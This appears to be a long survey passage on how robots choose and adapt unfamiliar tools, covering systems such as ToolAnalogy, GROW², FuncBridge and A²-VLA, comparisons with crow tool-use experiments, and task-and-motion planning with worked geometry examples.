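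These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have mostly been evaluated on other tests. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored 80% at choosing tools in the test by Elmoghany and colleagues, which counts a list of suggestions as correct if any of them matches the tool a person used. In June 2026, *Beyond APIs* introduced PhysTool-Bench, a different benchmark with almost the same name. One of its tasks is to name every tool in a picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 56% of them. Neither result shows how well a current model would do with a cracked plunger.

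### Varying a tool to find out what matters

A robot can also experiment in simulation before it chooses a tool. *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning* describes ToolAnalogy, a system that a team at Brown University built to do this. It starts from a tool the robot can already use, such as a toy hockey stick for pulling in a puck.

1. The system reconstructs the hockey stick and the scene in a physics simulator.
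2. A vision-language model, GPT-5.2, receives a picture of the task and a description of the robot's movements, and proposes features of the stick that might decide success. It does this ten times, and the system keeps the six most popular: the length and thickness of the shaft, the length, thickness and width of the blade, and the angle between blade and shaft.
3. A shape editor produces versions of the stick in which only one feature has changed. The simulator can also change the stick's mass.
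4. The simulated robot tries to pull the puck with each version. If changing a feature changes the success rate, the system treats that feature as a cause of success. Blade thickness and blade width turned out to make almost no difference, while the other four and mass did.
5. The system tests combinations of the features that matter and finds the range of values that work.
6. Given a depth image of a new object, it stretches and bends the simulated hockey stick until the two match as closely as possible. The altered stick's measurements serve as estimates of the new object's, and the system accepts the object if they fall within the working ranges.

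Discarding irrelevant features early saves a lot of work in step 5. With three values per feature, five features make $3^5 = 243$ combinations and seven make 2,187.

### A worked case: length and tip angle

The following invented numbers show where a working range comes from. Suppose the robot's hand can operate between 20 and 75 centimetres from its base. The hook has to go behind the puck, at 105 centimetres, and drag it in to 75. Let $\ell$ be the distance from the grip to the hook.

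At the start the hand is $105 - \ell$ centimetres from the base. This can be at most 75, so $\ell$ must be at least 30. At the end the hand is $75 - \ell$ centimetres from the base. This must be at least 20, so $\ell$ can be at most 55. A 70-centimetre stick reaches the puck, but the hand would have to finish 5 centimetres from the base. The upper limit comes entirely from the robot's body, and a longer arm mounted differently would have a different limit.

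Now take the angle $\alpha$ between the blade and the shaft, where 90 degrees makes an L and 180 degrees a straight stick. At 90 degrees the blade pulls the puck straight back. As the blade opens further, the puck tends to slide along it and off the end, and friction can hold it only while

$$\tan(\alpha - 90^\circ) \le \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between blade and puck. If $\mu$ is 0.4, the angle can be at most about 112 degrees. At the other extreme, a blade folded back against the shaft leaves no room for the puck, so assume that angles below 50 degrees fail.

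A 45-centimetre cane with a 70-degree hook passes both the length and angle tests, while a selfie stick of the same length with a 150-degree tip fails on angle. A crowbar of the right length with a 90-degree hook passes both tests but would be useless if the arm couldn't lift it, so the system also varies mass.

With a slippery blade ($\mu = 0.1$), the largest workable angle would fall to about 96 degrees. ToolAnalogy doesn't estimate the friction of new objects, because the robot would have to handle each one to measure it. A range of angles that is right in the simulator can therefore be wrong for a particular cane.

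### Pulling, scooping and reaching

The Brown team tested ToolAnalogy on three jobs. The first was pulling in the puck. In the second, a robot arm that could scoop sweets with a wooden spoon had to find a substitute among nine objects, including a toy shoe, a plastic cup and a metal serving spoon. In the third, a four-legged robot had to choose a step from eight platforms, including boxes and crates. The researchers tried every object with the real robots to find out which ones worked.

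Each method then ranked the objects and got as many guesses as there were workable objects. Its score is the share of those guesses that were workable objects, averaged over ten runs for methods whose answers vary from run to run.

| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAnalogy | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, given pictures | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, also given object dimensions | 15% | 0% | 0% |
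| DINOv3, which matches visual features | 50% | 0% | – |
| MAGIC, which also compares curvature | 50% | 0% | – |
| CoTDet, a vision model that predicts what objects are useful for | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Simulation with a full 3D model of every object | 100% | 50% | 100% |

ToolAnalogy beat every method that didn't have full models, except on reaching, where CoTDet matched it. However, the averages and their spread across runs suggest that only two objects worked for pulling, two for scooping and three for reaching, so a single object can change a run's score by a half or a third.

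If those counts are right, random guessing would score about 29% on pulling, 22% on scooping and 38% on reaching. GPT-5.2 did worse than that on all three, so it was apparently using a criterion that favored the wrong objects. The researchers report that methods relying on images tended to rank the two crowbars too highly. Crowbars look like good hooks, but these were too heavy for the arm.

Scooping was hard even with full models. The simulator treats objects as rigid, but the toy shoe bends, and the metal spoon's weight was distributed differently than in the simulation. The researchers attributed problems with only these two of the 24 objects to differences between simulation and reality.

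The software that divides an object into parts succeeded only about 66% of the time. It couldn't separate the blade from the shaft in one downloaded model of a hockey stick until somebody painted the blade a different colour.

### Hollow objects

ToolAnalogy's matching step goes wrong with hollow objects, such as a table that might serve as a step. It represents the two shapes as clouds of points, $P_1$ with $n$ points and $P_2$ with $m$, and minimises the *Chamfer distance* between them:

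$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{x \in P_1} \lVert x - \mathrm{NN}(x, P_2) \rVert + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{y \in P_2} \lVert y - \mathrm{NN}(y, P_1) \rVert,$$

where $\mathrm{NN}$ is the nearest point in the other cloud. This is half the average distance from the first shape to the second, plus half the average distance back.

For reaching, the original tool is a solid box, which the system resizes to match the table. Suppose that 90% of the table's points lie on its top and 10% on its legs. If the box is as tall as the table, its sides pass through the empty space between the legs. If half of the box's points are an average of 10 centimetres from the nearest part of the table, the distance between the two shapes is about 2.5 centimetres. A thin slab around the tabletop matches the top closely and misses only the legs. If the points on the legs are an average of 25 centimetres from the slab, the distance is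 only 1.25 centimetres. The system therefore chooses the slab and badly underestimates the table's height.

For hollow objects, the researchers instead show a vision-language model the new object next to the smallest and largest boxes that worked, and ask whether it falls between them in size. This avoids the problem of empty space, but it takes about 134 seconds per object. It was also less accurate than matching shapes across all the tests, because the model missed small differences in angle, length and thickness.

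### Which object, and which part of it

Deng and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to choose tools, with much better results. Their system, GROW², queries the model about the parts of objects as well as whole objects. The language models in *CreativityBench* did poorly on a similar task.

The model first lists the objects in a picture. It receives a cropped image of each one and lists that object's parts, such as a rim, handle or blade. It then chooses a tool, which part of it to grasp, which part to use, and which part of the target to use it on. For example, it may choose the rim of a plate to cut a cake when there is no knife.

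Other programs find the exact location of the rim, so the model doesn't have to. They reconstruct the plate in three dimensions from a single colour and depth image, outline the rim in views from eight directions, and combine the outlines. A motion planner then moves the arm according to rules people wrote for each type of task.

Deng and colleagues tested GROW² in 100 simulated scenes, 20 for each of five jobs: pounding, cutting, lifting, sweeping and pouring. Each scene had a target and three to five candidate tools. GROW² succeeded in 87% of attempts, compared with 33% for MOKA, an earlier system in which a vision-language model picks points directly on the image. Two other methods succeeded in only 47% and 42% even though the tool was chosen for them, so finding the right part of the tool accounted for much of the difficulty.

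Lifting, where the robot has to insert a thin, straight part of the tool into the target and raise it, shows this best, as it leaves little room for error. GROW² succeeded 82% of the time, while no other method got above 20%. Without the reconstruction and the eight views, GROW² dropped to 60% on lifting and 63% overall.

In 50 trials with a real arm, success rates were similar to those in simulation. The most common cause of failure was choosing an unsuitable tool or part.

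### Whether a picture is enough

GROW² chooses a tool using one picture and the model's existing knowledge, without simulating any candidates. Its 87% result is the best evidence here that this approach can work. The five people who took PhysToolBench also had only pictures, and they answered about 90% of the questions correctly.

But the same GPT-5.2 scored between 0% and 20% when it ranked objects for the Brown team. The choice of candidate objects probably explains much of the difference. Deng and colleagues picked theirs at random from a varied collection, placed them all within the robot's reach, and made sure that at least one would work. A model can often solve such a scene using general knowledge about which kinds of object have a sharp edge or a flat face, and the right answer is never that none of the objects will work. For pulling, the Brown team offered seven long objects that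 might all look suitable in a photograph, so choosing between them takes measurements.

A picture doesn't show how much an object weighs, how much the robot's arm can lift or how far it can reach. But the Brown team told GPT-5.2 which robot would do the job and how it would move, and adding the objects' dimensions in one version didn't improve the results, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. When GPT-5.2 only had to suggest which features might matter, it missed about 4% of the relevant ones. It seems to have been able to identify length and weight as important for pulling, but not to work out how long an object needed to be or how heavy it could be.

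Simulation supplies those limits if somebody has modelled the scene and the robot already has a working skill to test. The object's weight still has to be found separately. ToolAnalogy's robot estimates it by lifting the chosen object and reading the torque in its own joints, and stops if the object is too heavy. Deng and colleagues suggest adding a simulated check to GROW², so that it would pick another tool if the first one failed.

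The model would still be useful for judgments that such a check leaves out. A dustpan and a plate can have similarly shaped edges, so a simulator that tests only whether the edge goes through the cake would accept either.

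## Carrying a skill over to an unfamiliar tool

A robot that has chosen the right object still has to move it correctly. Suppose it has learned to pull in a puck with one hooked stick and must do the same with another that has a longer shaft and a wider hook. If it repeats the movement it learned, the hook will end up in the wrong place.

### From the wrist to the tip

The robot controls its wrist, but the work happens at the functional region. Between the two lie the grip and the shape of the tool. Roboticists describe each link in this chain with a *transform*, a matrix that records the position and orientation (together called the *pose*) of one thing relative to another. Multiplying the transforms gives the pose of the functional region:

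$$T_{\text{region}} = T_{\text{wrist}}\; T_{\text{grip}}\; T_{\text{shape}}.$$

Here $T_{\text{wrist}}$ is the wrist's pose relative to the robot's base, $T_{\text{grip}}$ is the tool's pose relative to the wrist, and $T_{\text{shape}}$ is the functional region's pose relative to the rest of the tool. To put the region at a desired pose $T^*_{\text{region}}$, the robot has to work backwards:

$$T_{\text{wrist}} = T^*_{\text{region}}\,\bigl(T_{\text{grip}}\,T_{\text{shape}}\bigr)^{-1}.$$

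A new tool shape or a new grip on the same tool changes the last factor, so the wrist must follow a new path to produce the same effect.

On a flat table the calculation needs only some trigonometry. Put the robot's base at the origin, with $x$ pointing straight ahead and $y$ to the left. Let $\ell$ be the distance from the grip to the bend where the blade begins, $\alpha$ the angle between blade and shaft (90 degrees makes an L), and $\theta$ the angle by which the shaft points left of straight ahead. If the wrist is at $(x_w, y_w)$, the bend is at

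$$x = x_w + \ell\cos\theta, \qquad y = y_w + \ell\sin\theta,$$

and the blade points $\theta + 180^\circ - \alpha$ to the left of straight ahead. To pull a puck straight back, the blade should lie crosswise, at 90 degrees, so the shaft has to point in the direction $\theta = \alpha - 90^\circ$.

Suppose the bend must go from 100 centimetres in front of the base to 70 centimetres. For two invented sticks, the wrist has to move like this:

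| | Short stick | Long stick |
|---|---|---|
| Grip to bend | 40 cm | 60 cm |
| Angle between blade and shaft | 90° | 120° |
| Direction of the shaft | Straight ahead | 30° to the left |
| Wrist at the start | 60 cm ahead | 48 cm ahead, 30 cm to the right |
| Wrist at the end | 30 cm ahead | 18 cm ahead, 30 cm to the right |

If the robot moves the long stick along the short stick's path, the bend starts 20 centimetres beyond the puck and stops at 90 centimetres, so it can drag the puck at most about 10 centimetres. Even that is unlikely, because the blade now slants by 30 degrees and the puck tends to slide off the end.

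In the earlier example of a working range for hooks, a 120-degree blade failed for this reason when the coefficient of friction was 0.4. That robot always kept the shaft pointing straight ahead. A robot that can turn its wrist by 30 degrees can use the same stick, so whether an object is suitable depends partly on how well the robot can adapt its movement.

Longer tools also magnify mistakes. A 5-degree error at the wrist moves the bend of the short stick by 3.5 centimetres and the bend of the long stick by 5.2 centimetres.

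None of this is difficult once someone has specified the tool's functional region and how it should move. Both are obvious for a hooked stick, but a robot that has to use a shoe as a hammer needs some way to work them out.

### Three points on a tool

*KETO* (Qin, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reduced each tool to three marked points, called keypoints, that describe a manipulation. The robot holds the tool at the *grasp point* and touches the target with the *function point*. The tool should push along the line from the function point to the *effect point*, which may lie off the tool.

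The experimenters marked two points in the scene for each task, one where the contact should happen ($x_{\text{target}}$) and one showing which way the force should go ($x_{\text{receiver}}$). An optimiser then looks for a tool pose that satisfies two conditions as closely as possible:

$$x_{\text{function}} \approx x_{\text{target}}, \qquad (x_{\text{effect}} - x_{\text{function}}) \parallel (x_{\text{receiver}} - x_{\text{target}}).$$

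This takes a few milliseconds. It is easier than the general problem because the gripper always grasps from above and the tool moves parallel to the table.

A neural network receives the tool's surface as a cloud of points and proposes 256 sets of the three keypoints, and a second network predicts which set is most likely to succeed. The simulated robot acts on that set and records whether it completed the task. Nobody labels the right points by hand, although a handmade rule supplied the first round of proposals. Qin and colleagues collected about 100,000 examples for each of three tasks: hammering in a nail, pushing a row of objects, and poking an object inside a narrow tunnel. They trained separate networks for each task, so the same object can have different keypoints in different tasks.

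The method succeeded more often than the handmade rule, a network that went directly from the point cloud to a movement, or copying the keypoints of the most similar training tool. The experimenters used the same generator to make 600 tools for training and another 600 for testing, so the test tools were new but of a familiar kind. They also tried training on hammers and testing on other shapes, and called the results promising. They measured success only in simulation.

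A person had decided in advance that three points were enough to describe a tool. They are enough for hitting and poking, but they don't show whether a hook curves enough to keep a ring from slipping off.

### Predicting how the points should move

KETO's optimiser gives the robot one pose to reach, whereas *FuncBridge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts a whole movement. The researchers trained a simulated robot with a hammer, a T-shaped object, a pickaxe and a mustard bottle, then tested it with a scoop, a shoe and a book. The tasks were hitting a cube, sweeping a cylinder and hooking a ball to pull it in.

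1. The experimenter marks the point on the tool that should do the work and the point on the target that it should act on.
2. Software adds five more points spread across the tool.
3. A planning network predicts how all seven points will move across the camera image over the next few moments.
4. An execution policy receives these predicted tracks, the camera image and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces the robot's actions.

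The point of splitting the problem is that the planner can learn from video alone, with no record of what the robot's joints were doing. Only the execution policy needs robot demonstrations, which are expensive to collect on real robots. (In simulation, a motion planner produced them.)

The table shows how often each method succeeded with the three unseen tools. Each figure comes from 270 attempts. The methods in the first two rows go directly from images to actions.

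| Method | Hitting | Sweeping | Hooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 9% | 30% | 14% |
| Diffusion policy | 17% | 27% | 9% |
| ATM, which predicts the tracks of arbitrary points | 8% | 25% | 14% |
| FuncBridge | 36% | 45% | 23% |

FuncBridge was clearly better at all three jobs, but it still failed more than half the time. Its success rate ranged from 71% for sweeping with the scoop to 17% for hooking with the shoe. The scoring was fairly strict, since an attempt counted only if the tool acted on the object with its marked point, so knocking the cube with the wrong end of the shoe was a failure.

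In another experiment, on hitting, Zhou and colleagues replaced the planner's predictions with tracks they had extracted in advance for the test tools. Success rose to 49%, so better planning would help, but the execution policy failed in about half the attempts even with good tracks to follow.

They compared several other kinds of guidance in the same way. A picture marking where to grasp and hit gave 20%, a video of a person doing the task gave 19%, and the frames of a successful robot video gave 23%. Removing the background from those frames raised the figure to 32%. The keypoint tracks contain much less information than the video, but most of what they leave out is the tool's appearance, which a policy trained on four tools can easily rely on too much.

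Demonstrations with more tools helped at first, raising the success rate for hitting from 16% with one tool to 36% with four, but seven tools raised it only to 39%. When GPT-6 Astra chose the marked points instead of a person, success fell only from 36% to 31%. Its mistakes included choosing the top side of the book.

It's less clear how unfamiliar the test tools were. Zhou and colleagues held them out of the robot demonstrations, but they don't rule out that the planner had seen the tools in its videos. In one experiment they added 525 videos of people hitting things. These videos included the scoop, the shoe and the book, but success rose by only three points. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the difficulty is in carrying out the movement.

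On a real robot arm, FuncBridge hit the target with an unseen T-shaped object in 70% of attempts, compared with 30% for flow matching. However, the system doesn't adapt its grip, and its developers say it is still limited when an unseen tool requires a substantially different movement.

### Changing the grip

Kedia and colleagues' SimToolReal learned from reward to move random tool-like shapes through a series of poses. Its five-fingered hand can turn a tool after picking it up, which changes the tool's pose relative to the hand, $T_{\text{grip}}$, and can help the arm avoid an awkward path.

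Kedia and colleagues showed this with a brush lying on a table. A robot that kept its grip fixed could sweep when the brush started in roughly the right orientation. When the brush started on its side, the robot's arm had to do all the turning, and it hit the table. SimToolReal turned the brush 90 degrees in the robot's fingers and then swept.

SimToolReal's policy receives the tool's pose, a rough box around the handle and the next goal pose, but no information about the functional region. It therefore can't distinguish the head of a hammer from that of a spatula with a similar handle. Only the human video specifies where the head should go, and a person has to demonstrate each tool separately. SimToolReal carries over the ability to grasp, turn and hold unfamiliar shapes, but not a hammering movement from one hammer to another.

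The 120 real-robot trials covered the 24 paths in a test called DexToolBench. On average, the robot reached 79% of the goal poses. It completed 70 trials and stopped partway through the other 50.

The erasers, which need no turning, always reached the end. The claw hammer averaged 100% for swinging downwards, while the short screwdriver scored 38% when it had to stand upright and spin. Almost 44% of the failures happened because the vision system lost track of the tool, often because the robot's fingers hid it. In another 35%, the robot dropped the tool.

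These scores measure how much of the pose sequence the robot followed, not whether the nail went in. The robot reaches a goal when four reference points are all within 2 centimetres of their targets. Those points lie about 7 centimetres from the centre of the handle, so a tilt of 16 degrees moves them by roughly 2 centimetres. The same tilt moves a hammer head 20 centimetres from the centre by more than 5 centimetres, so the robot can reach the goal and still miss the nail.

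*EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that its policy reached an average of 82% of goal poses on four tool tasks with similar hardware, compared with 33% for a policy that explored by moving each joint separately.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DexMimicAnything* that the path of the tool isn't enough guidance. The same path can require different finger positions on a thick handle and a thin one, and a policy trained by reward has to discover them by trial and error. Their policy therefore receives the recorded motions of both the tool and a human hand, along with the positions of points on the tool's surface near the fingers, since two tools that look different overall may have similar handles.

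Yang and colleagues trained their policy on 40 hours of demonstrations with 34 simple shapes, mostly prisms and cylinders. In simulation, it then followed 70% of the test movements with nine unseen objects, including hammers, a screwdriver and light bulbs, compared with 9.5% for a version of SimToolReal that they had adapted to their hand. On a real robot, their policy completed six tool-use tasks with unseen tools 71% of the time. But the robot still follows a recorded movement, so a person has again worked out where the tool should go.

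### Testing a guess before using it

*A²-VLA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from FuncBridge's) is an attempt to automate that step. The system starts with ten demonstrations of a task for each of 5 to 12 tools. GPT-6 Astra does the analysis.

1. It reconstructs the demonstrated scenes and tools in a physics simulator.
2. It compares the tools and proposes which part of each one does the work, and which of that part's properties matter.
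3. It swaps in a different tool, computes a new path for the arm that gives the proposed region the same movement as before, and runs the simulation.
4. If the attempt fails, it examines the contacts and images, revises the region or its properties, and tries again.
5. It saves the procedures that worked and applies them to unseen tools, which it also tests in simulation before the real robot moves.

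One task is to lift a keyring off one peg and move it to another. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the first region the system picked on a new tool missed the ring completely. A second also failed to enter the ring, and a third entered it but tilted forward, so the ring slid off. The system finally chose a flat or slightly hollow stretch near the tip, which has to stay almost level during the lift, a set of requirements that three keypoints could not have expressed.

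The robot's policy receives the result as 12 numbers. For the hook, three give its position, three give the direction it opens, and six describe the line it lies along. If that line has direction $t$, the six numbers are the distinct entries of the matrix $t\,t^{\mathsf T}$, which is the same for $t$ and $-t$. For example, the directions $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8, 0)$ both give 0.36, 0.64, 0, 0.48, 0 and 0. This is sensible because a line has no front or back, and the policy shouldn't have to learn that two descriptions mean the same thing.

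The policy is a modified version of π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers added some training examples in which they had displaced the functional region and recomputed the arm's path back to the demonstrated one. These examples were meant to make the policy use the 12 numbers instead of just repeating the wrist movements in its demonstrations.

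#### Simulation results

The first test did not use the policy. The researchers took each method's guess about an unseen tool, computed the arm's path from it and ran that path in simulation. A²-VLA's average success rate across the keyring task, cutting sand and lifting a plate onto a higher shelf was 86.1%. The average was 37.8% when GPT-6 Astra named the region without the surrounding procedure, and the best earlier method reached 26.9%.

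Revision accounts for only part of the improvement. A²-VLA already averaged about 62% before its first revision, presumably because it could use procedures saved from the training tools. Testing and revising added the remaining 24 points.

Training on a wider variety of tools also helped. With one training tool, the success rate on the keyring task averaged 56% across unseen tools, but ranged from 0% to 100% for individual tools. With five, the average was 81% and the lowest rate for any unseen tool was 79%. A rule derived from analyzing one tool can apparently work perfectly with some hooks and not at all with others.

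The 86.1% is still generous because the system had revised its guesses in reconstructed scenes, using the outcome of the same kind of attempt that the test then scored. This is a reasonable way to prepare a real robot, but errors in the reconstruction don't count against the system until the robot moves.

#### Real-robot results

The real robot did much worse. The table gives the average success rate over the three tasks. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, except in the second row, where it comes from 60.

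| Method | Training tools | Unseen tools |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 with no information about the region | 22.0% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra moving the wrist directly | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| A²-VLA without revision in simulation | 35.3% | 22.0% |
| A²-VLA | 46.0% | 35.3% |
| The same policy with regions supplied by people | 54.0% | 47.3% |

On unseen tools, A²-VLA succeeded in 53 attempts and plain π0.5 in 7, a difference of 30.7 percentage points.

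The last row lets us separate errors in analysing the tools from errors in controlling the robot. When people supplied the functional regions for both training and testing, success on unseen tools rose by 12 points, roughly what the system loses by analysing tools less well than a person. But the robot still failed in 52.7% of attempts. Most of these failures seem to come from the policy, which may not move the region as intended even when it has the right one. Some could also come from the 12 numbers, if they leave out something important.

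The same row contains evidence that the description works. With regions supplied by people, the policy is mediocre at these tasks, but its success rate fell by only 6.7 points when it changed from training tools to unseen ones. Plain π0.5 lost almost four fifths of its successes in the same change.

The approach only works if the new tool can do the job with essentially the same movement of its functional region. A person with a straight stick instead of a hook might tap the puck from behind in a series of small arcs. Adjusting the path of a hook's pull cannot produce that motion, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some transfer between tools needs more than adjusting a path.

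### Whether a larger policy would need any of this

All these methods give the robot a separate description of the tool, its path or its working part. Many researchers doubt that such descriptions will be needed for long. They expect a large enough policy trained on varied enough data to learn whatever it needs to know about hooks and edges, and they think a description designed by people will eventually hinder it.

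In *π0.7*, the technical report on a successor to π0.5, Ai, Amin and colleagues state the principle that general abilities emerge from large and diverse datasets. They concede that earlier vision-language-action models had shown little ability to recombine skills. To address this, they label each training episode with how well and how fast the robot performed, and sometimes with an image of what the scene should look like after the next step. The policy can then learn from clumsy attempts without imitating the clumsiness.

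Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the developers had collected no demonstrations. Given a single instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job, but it did much better with step-by-step spoken guidance. After a long search, the developers found two training episodes in which a robot pushed in or moved an air fryer's basket, along with some data from another robot. They say these looked quite different from what the robot did in the test.

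This is evidence of recombination, but only weak evidence about tool use, because the robot has to open and close an appliance and doesn't hold one object to change another. GEN-1.5, another general policy, has used a banana as a brush, which is more relevant to whether a skill carries over to an unfamiliar tool.

A different result from Physical Intelligence may be more relevant, even though it involves no tool. The π0.7 policy folded T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms after learning to fold laundry only on a much smaller robot. It succeeded about as often as expert human operators who were also new to the task on those arms. Changing the arm is much like changing the tool, because the robot must move differently to have the same effect on the cloth. The policy adapted without anyone giving it a formula for the difference.

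The strongest evidence on the other side is A²-VLA's comparison with π0.5, since both used the same pretrained policy and the same training budget. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixel to Poses*, found a smaller advantage in a different kind of test. They trained a network to predict how a tool would move, using about 3,100 videos of people working with tools and ignoring the person's hand. A second network used those predictions to control a robot. On six jobs, including hammering, pouring and slicing, the system succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 33% for π0.5.

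According to Wang and colleagues, π0.5 was good at picking up the tools but failed to orient them correctly, for example to line up a hammer's head. That fits the idea that it lacked a usable description of the tool's geometry. But every policy in this comparison had trained on 100 robot demonstrations of each job, so the result concerns precise control after practice and provides little evidence about unfamiliar tools.

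The same experiments also show that Wang and colleagues' structured system improved with size, so structure and size are not really alternatives. On hammering and pouring, the smallest version, with 1.2 billion parameters, succeeded 41% of the time, while versions with 1.9 and 2.8 billion succeeded 60% and 66% of the time. A supporter of larger models could reasonably take this as good news.

A²-VLA's results also provide some support for the general approach. GPT-6 Astra, moving the wrist directly without a trained robot policy, did about as well with unseen tools as with the training tools, and far better than π0.5. On cutting sand it scored 30%, against 26% for the full A²-VLA system, although with only 20 attempts the difference means little.

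People have been supplying less of the structure. KETO fixed the number and meaning of its keypoints. In FuncBridge, a person normally marks the most important point, but a general model can do it almost as well. In A²-VLA, a general model decides which properties of the tool to describe. Better general models should improve such systems, at least until a single policy can handle both the analysis and the control.

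It is hard to tell whether that has already happened, because none of these comparisons includes π0.7. They mainly compare against π0.5, from 2025. An informative test would measure how much π0.7's score drops from familiar tools to unseen ones on tasks like the keyring. If π0.7 has learned the geometry for itself, its score should drop only a few points, as the score of the policy with human-supplied regions did, and telling π0.7 where the hook is should make little difference.

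## Planning several steps with tools

Even a robot that can pull in a puck with an unfamiliar hook may first have to use a shorter stick to get the hook, if the hook is out of reach. Getting the hook doesn't move the puck, so this step is useful only because it makes the next one possible. A plan that contains such a step is an *instrumental plan*.

In the standard test for animals, a short stick can reach a longer stick, but only the longer one can reach the food. *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes* lists three reasons why this is hard. The animal has to recognise that a tool can work on something other than food, resist poking at the food with the short stick, and fit one action inside a larger one. Chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and capuchin monkeys have all passed the test without special training.

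### Crows with two sticks

In *Spontaneous Metatool Use by New Caledonian Crows*, Taylor, Hunt and colleagues (2007) tested seven wild-caught crows. Meat lay 15 centimetres deep in a horizontal hole. An 18-centimetre stick lay behind the bars of a box 1.75 metres away, too far in for a beak to reach. A second box held a stone, and a 5-centimetre stick lay in front of the two boxes.

Six of the seven crows started correctly, by using the short stick on the box that held the long one, and four of them got the meat on the first trial. Three of those four went straight through the sequence, while the fourth made one wasted trip to the hole with the short stick. The other three crows first succeeded on trials 5, 19 and 23. Two of them had started correctly but failed to get the long stick out.

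Taylor and colleagues concluded that the crows had reasoned by analogy, inferring that if a stick can fetch food that is out of reach, it can also fetch another stick.

A simpler explanation is that the crows combined several habits. Before the test, each crow had practised three actions ten times each: getting meat out of a hole with the long stick, pulling the long stick from the box by an end that stuck out, and trying in vain to reach the meat in the hole with the short stick. Wimpenny and colleagues compare this with Epstein's pigeons, which joined separately trained actions into a new sequence. They also point out that the stone was a weak alternative, because New Caledonian crows don't normally get food with stones and might ignore one anyway.

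Taylor and colleagues' second experiment shows how strong such habits can be. The researchers swapped the sticks, so that the long one lay in the open and the crows could take it straight to the hole. All six crows tested put it into the box first, though they usually stopped within a moment. None took the short stick to the hole.

### Controls for chained habits

Wimpenny and colleagues tested the explanation by varying what the crows had practised. Three crows had pulled tools out of transparent tubes with their beaks, and three had only seen the tubes empty. All three experienced crows used one tool to get another on their first trials. The inexperienced crows did so in only 4 of their first 20 trials and got no food that way, though one later learned to. Practice clearly helped, but perhaps only by teaching the crows that the tubes were worth attention.

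The second experiment therefore used a wire frame in which the crows had found food and stones, but never tools. A crow called Corbeau, new to the study, used a stick to pull out another stick on his first trial that required it. Corbeau and two other crows also solved a version with three sticks in sequence, succeeding 62% to 100% of the time in the last block of trials. Wimpenny and colleagues think chaining can't explain this result, although it could explain the results of their first experiment and the 2007 experiment.

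However, the crows did not plan precisely. They went for the sticks first more often when the food was deeper, but the stick they pulled out was frequently too short. They chose longer sticks when they could reach all the sticks with their beaks. Using one tool to get another may have made it harder for them to judge length, but they did this easier version last, so practice could also explain the difference. In Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues' *Complex cognition and behavioural innovation in New Caledonian crows* (2010), some crows solved a three-stage problem although they had previously used string and tools only to get food, which also counts against simple chaining.

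In all these tests, a crow could look from one part of the problem to the next and decide as it went. Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, put each part behind a screen. In one task, the crow started with a stick and had to fetch a stone from one tube, ignore another tube that held a stick, and drop the stone on a platform to release meat. Eight of the 11 crows that began with this task reached the pass mark of 16 correct trials out of 20, four of them with five errors or fewer.

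A crow that needed 40 trials could have learned where to go from the results of earlier ones. The next experiment is more convincing because it mixed three kinds of trial, including some in which the crow had to use a stone to get a stick and others in which it had to take the same kind of stone straight to the meat and ignore the sticks. The crow therefore couldn't rely on one fixed response to a stone. Three of eight crows passed within 60 trials and a fourth after 69. One that failed had made no errors in the earlier task. This is good evidence that some crows can plan, but it gives little reason to think they do it easily, since they also needed a lot of training and made an average of about 31 errors in the harder of two preparatory stages.

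### Why a robot needs a discrete plan

Marc Toussaint, the roboticist who questioned the value of the hide-and-seek experiment, worked on the same kind of problem with the three researchers behind Virtual Tools. *Differentiable Physics and Stable Modes for Tool-Use and Manipulation Planning* (Toussaint, Allen and colleagues, 2018) used *combined task and motion planning*. Task planning chooses which actions to take and in what order, and motion planning finds the exact movements. They have to be done together because a sensible-looking order may require a movement the arm can't make.

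It might seem enough to give a computer a physics simulator and let it adjust the robot's movement bit by bit until the target ends up in the right place. A one-dimensional example shows why this fails. A ball rests 50 centimetres from a robot, and the robot's hand sweeps outward to a distance $\theta$. The ball ends up at

$$b(\theta) = \max(50, \theta).$$

The ball should end up at 60 centimetres, so the error is $(b - 60)^2$, where $b$ is the ball's position. If the hand stops at 55, moving it slightly further reduces the error, and the adjustment works. If the hand stops at 30, it doesn't reach the ball, so moving it to 31 changes nothing. The slope of the error is then exactly zero, and the computer can't use it to work out that the hand should touch the ball. The problem is harder with two sticks, because the ball doesn't move until there is a complete chain of contacts from hand to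 stick to ball.

Toussaint and colleagues deal with this by dividing a plan into *contact modes*. A mode is a stretch of movement in which the relevant contacts stay the same, for example while the hand holds a stick and the stick's hook touches a ball. Within one mode, small changes to the movement have smooth effects, so an optimiser can improve it. Logical rules describe which modes can follow which, and a search program lists possible sequences. For each sequence $a_{1:K}$ of $K$ actions, the optimiser looks for a path $x(t)$ for the robot and objects that minimises

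$$\int_0^T f_{\text{path}}(x(t))\,dt,$$

where $f_{\text{path}}$ penalises sharp accelerations of the robot's joints. The path must also obey the physical constraints of every mode and end with the goal achieved.

The optimiser works on the whole path at once, so if the robot will later hit a ball with a stick, it can choose a grip that suits the hit. A robot that settled each step before considering the next could easily pick up the stick in a way that made the hit impossible.

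### The two sticks as a sequence of modes

Suppose the robot's hand can work between 20 and 75 centimetres from its base, and consider only distances straight ahead. A short stick lies with its near end at 40 centimetres, a long stick with its near end at 90, and a ball at 115. Each stick has a crosspiece at the near end, where the hand grips it, and a hook at the far end. The hook is 25 centimetres from the grip on the short stick and 50 on the long one. The sticks lie to one side, clear of the ball. (All these numbers are invented.)

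| Mode | Contacts | Hand's distance from the base |
|---|---|---|
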